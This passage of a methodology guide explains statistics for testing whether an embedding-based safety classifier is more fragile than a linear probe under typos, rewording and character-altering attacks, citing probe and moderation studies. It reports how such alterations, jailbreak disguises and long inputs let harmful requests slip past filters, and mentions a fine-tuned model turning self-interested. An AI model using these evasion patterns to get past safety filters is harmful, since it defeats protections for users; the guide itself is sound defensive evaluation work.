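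Treating the four catch rates as coming from four separate groups of 500 texts would give an interval of −2.0 to 12.0, which shows no clear difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains why the paired interval is narrower. Some texts are hard for both classifiers, and subtracting one classifier's result from the other's on each text removes that shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing, together with averaging several answers to each question, can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. A safety classifier normally gives a text the same score each time, so only pairing helps here.

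Miller also gives a formula for choosing the number of texts before the test. For an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of δ at the usual 5% level, it reduces here to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / δ²

With s = 0.5, detecting a 5-point excess takes about 785 harmful texts, and detecting a 3-point excess takes about 2,180. A test with 500 texts would miss a true 5-point excess about 39% of the time. The value of s depends on how much the two classifiers' misses overlap, so the developer needs a small pilot to estimate it. If the two classifiers in the example had no new misses in common, s would be 0.75 and detecting a 5-point excess would take about 1,780 texts.

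### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal fragility

With only 100 harmful texts, the interval for the same 5-point excess would be −4.8 to 14.8. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the candidate could still be losing nearly 15 points more than the probe. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading such a result as "no difference" one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature.

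Testing the two drops separately leads to a similar error. Suppose the candidate's drop is 6 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 11.5, and the probe's is 4 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 9.5. Only the first is significant, but the excess is 2 points and its interval would probably include zero. As *Interaction effect* explains, a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another don't show that the groups differ, so the developer has to test the excess itself.

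No test can confirm that an excess is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing a margin in advance, based on the smallest difference that would matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out an excess above the margin and one below its negative. Running each test at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether a 90% interval lies entirely between those two limits.

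Suppose the developer sets a margin of 3 points and then measures an excess of 1 point on 2,000 harmful texts. The 90% interval is −0.8 to 2.8, which lies within the margin, so the two classifiers are equally fragile for practical purposes. With 500 texts, the interval would be −2.7 to 4.7, and the developer could establish neither a difference nor equivalence. Even if the true excess were zero, a test with 2,000 texts would establish equivalence only about 70% of the time.

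The developer has to set the margin before measuring, because otherwise they can widen it until the result fits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) avoids part of this problem by reporting the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, which would be ±2.8 points in the example above. Readers can then apply their own margin. Kaplan also compares results with a reference margin of 5 points, but acknowledges that he did not fix it before measuring.

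His results also show that a finding of equivalence can depend on the test condition. He fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it had become more self-interested than a version trained only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the share of well-behaved answers differed by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points worse to 1.4 points better. With reasoning switched off, the same model was 30.4 points worse. Two classifiers that are equivalent under typos may likewise differ greatly under rewording.

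### Many versions of one text

The intervals so far assume that the texts are independent. If a developer makes ten altered versions of each of 200 harmful texts, the test has 2,000 altered texts but only 200 sources. A harmful text that is hard to recognise in one version is probably hard to recognise in the others.

If each source has m versions and ρ is the correlation between their values of eᵢ, the standard error grows by a factor of

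√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.92. The interval for the 5-point excess then widens from 2.8–7.2 to 0.8–9.2, and the 2,000 texts give about as much precision as 540 independent ones. Such a correlation is plausible. Miller computed standard errors with and without this correction for MGSM, a set of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and the corrected error was 1.88 times as large. For a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected error was three times as large as the uncorrected one.

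A bootstrap is a simpler way to account for the correlation. The developer randomly draws as many source texts as were in the original test, with replacement. Each draw includes all versions of the text and both classifiers' verdicts on them. The developer recomputes the excess drop, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a bootstrap that resamples whole groups this way.

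The threshold adds uncertainty too. If it flags 10 of 1,000 harmless validation texts, the true false positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Resampling those texts and resetting both thresholds in each round includes this uncertainty in the interval.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, used this kind of bootstrap on a paired test. They altered the written form of characters in 980 Chinese texts and asked 12 language models to moderate the originals and the altered versions. They compared each altered text with its original under the same model, prompt and input format, which gave 176,916 pairs. These models judge text directly, so the study has no separate encoder and classifier to compare, but its statistical method also applies to embedding-based classifiers.

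The models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the originals. Three ways of computing the 95% interval give very different widths:

| What counts as independent | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Every pair (estimated from the published totals) | 75.4% to 76.0% |
| Every source text | 74.0% to 77.4% |
| Every model | 71.0% to 81.9% |

The first interval is far too narrow because each source text contributes about 180 pairs on average. The second shows how much the result might change with other texts and the same 12 models. The third shows how much it might change with other models, though 12 is a small number to resample. A developer who tests one encoder can compute only the second kind, so the conclusion applies only to that encoder.

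A net drop in accuracy can also hide changes in both directions. Accuracy in this study fell by only 5.0 points, even though 24.3% of the models' correct decisions became wrong. The published figures imply that about half of the original decisions were correct. The alterations therefore turned roughly 12 in every 100 decisions from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. A developer should report both counts for each classifier.

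### Different training runs

A neural network's results depend on the random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured how much. At Google DeepMind, they trained classifiers on Gemini's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used 100 seeds for each type of classifier and kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data. The table gives their weighted test error for four types:

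| Classifier | Typical seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Attention pooling | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MultiMax | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |

The last column shows how far the random seed can move a score, although a developer can't choose the best seed on test data without biasing the result. The seed hardly matters for the simple linear probe but matters much more for the other three, including a linear probe that takes the highest value along the text. If the candidate is a neural network, part of its excess drop may come from one unlucky training run.

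Whether the confidence interval should include variation across training seeds depends on the claim. A claim about one deployed filter concerns a single set of weights, so other seeds are irrelevant. To claim that neural networks are more fragile than linear probes on these embeddings, the developer has to train several networks with different seeds. Suppose the excess drop has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, and the standard error from 2,000 texts is 1.12 points. For one randomly chosen seed, the combined standard error is √(1.5² + 1.12²) = 1.87 points, and the interval widens from 2.8–7.2 to 1.3–8.7 points. Averaging over more seeds can shrink the part of the error that comes from the seeds, but adding texts cannot.

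Error bars that measure different sources of uncertainty are easy to confuse. In one chart by Kramár and colleagues, the bars for the probes show variation across seeds, while those for Gemini as a judge show uncertainty from the limited number of test texts. They explain the difference in an appendix, but a reader who sees only the chart could wrongly compare the lengths of the bars.

Kaplan's "null test" suggests a further check. He compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, where the true difference is zero, and on one set of questions 2 of 40 intervals wrongly excluded zero, about as many as chance would produce. For a matched probe, the developer could train two copies on random halves of the training data and compute the excess drop of one over the other. If two such copies often differ by 5 points, an excess of 5 points for the candidate is weak evidence of a weakness.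 (This adaptation is not Kaplan's.)

### What an average can hide

A single score can hide a complete failure on one type of attack. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the classifier with attention pooling had an overall error of 3.5%. It missed 2.4% of prompts disguised with known jailbreaks, 10.0% of short undisguised attacks, and 87.9% of attacks placed in very long inputs. The overall figure is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. (Applying the stated weights to the published rates gives about 7% instead of 3.5%, so the calculation may have left out some test sets.)

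Averages can also hide a reversal. *SinoGlyphBench* has two families of alteration, one that splits characters into their parts and one that uses look-alikes from other scripts. On a balanced subset with text input, models kept 83.6% of their correct decisions after splitting and 76.2% after look-alikes. When they received the same texts as images, they kept 78.1% after splitting and 80.7% after look-alikes.

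The developer should therefore report the excess drop for each family alongside the average. Reporting by family requires more texts, because dividing 2,000 harmful texts equally among five families leaves an interval of about ±4.9 points for each. It also produces more false findings. With ten independent families and no true differences, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 40%. *evalci* offers two standard corrections for this and applies them to every comparison.

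False positives need the same treatment. In *SinoGlyphBench*, the alterations raised the miss rate on harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate on other texts by 4.7 points. A 4.7-point rise would take a filter that normally flags 1% of harmless texts to 5.7%, almost six times as many. The per-text formula also works here if you count wrongly flagged harmless texts instead of catches. Harmless texts on sensitive subjects should have their own row, because Kramár and colleagues' averaged linear probe flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts but 11% of harmless cybersecurity questions.

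AUROC is worth including, but it can't replace the catch rate at a fixed threshold, because that rate can drop a lot without AUROC showing it, as happened in the typo study.

If the filter has a second stage, the classifier's confidence when it misses a text affects whether the miss can be corrected. Kramár and colleagues trust their probe when its score is very high or very low and send the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A perturbed harmful text with a very low score therefore never reaches the second stage. In the worked example, the candidate misses 39 of every 100 perturbed harmful texts. If 25 of those misses score below the lower cut-off, the second stage can recover at most 14. The developer should report this split for both classifiers, because classifiers with the same catch rate can differ in how many misses a second stage could correct.

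### A record of the test

A report should include enough detail for another developer to repeat the comparison and judge whether the control was fair. This includes the probe settings, which are easy to leave out and can change the result. On public classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger classifiers. If a matched probe were fitted that badly, almost any candidate would look good beside it on clean text, and the probe's drop in performance on adversarial text would be weak evidence about the embeddings.

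The record below is for the worked example. All its figures are invented, and the catch rates are the ones used throughout.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Encoder and pooling | Name and exact version of a frozen encoder with 384 numbers per text; mean of token vectors, scaled to length 1 |
| Training data | 20,000 clean texts from twelve datasets, split by source text; 1,000 altered texts for the refit probe |
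| Probe settings | Logistic regression, trained until the weights settled; penalty chosen on clean validation data, with the range of drops for similar penalties |
| Threshold rule | Flags 1% of clean harmless validation texts, then stays fixed; for the refit probe, 1% of altered harmless validation texts |
| Attack design and budget | Fixed set of typos and synonym swaps, made without either classifier; one version of each of 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless texts |
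| Intent check | Two people labelled 200 altered harmful texts without seeing the verdicts; 196 were still harmful |
| Candidate, clean / perturbed | 92% / 61% |
| Matched probe, clean / perturbed | 90% / 64% |
| Refit probe, clean / perturbed | 88% / 82% |
| False positives on altered harmless texts | Candidate 1.4%, matched probe 1.2%, refit probe 1.0% |
| Excess drop | 5 points, 95% interval 2.8 to 7.2, one training run |
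| Text-only baseline, clean / perturbed | Character sequences: 40% / 21% |
| Claim | The candidate is somewhat more fragile than a linear probe, and most of the loss they share is recoverable from the same embeddings |

The intent check needs more detail than a single percentage. In *SinoGlyphBench*, two people recovered the original character from 99% of 572 altered forms, including every look-alike. The published percentages imply that only about 30 of those forms were look-alikes, so the check provides much less evidence about that family, which did more damage in text. Recognising single characters also doesn't show that a reader would understand the whole message.

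A developer summarising the record can report that typos do not destroy the encoder's information about harm, because the refit probe catches 82% of the perturbed texts using the same embeddings. The developer can't conclude that replacing the classifier would not help, since a linear classifier trained on altered texts might recover much of the loss.

The results support this version: "On typos and synonym swaps that were not designed to fool either classifier, the candidate lost 31 points and a matched linear probe lost 26, a difference of 5 points (95% interval 2.8 to 7.2). A linear probe refit on altered texts caught 82% of them with 1% false positives, so the embeddings still separate most of these texts from harmless ones. We did not test rewording or attacks designed against the candidate."
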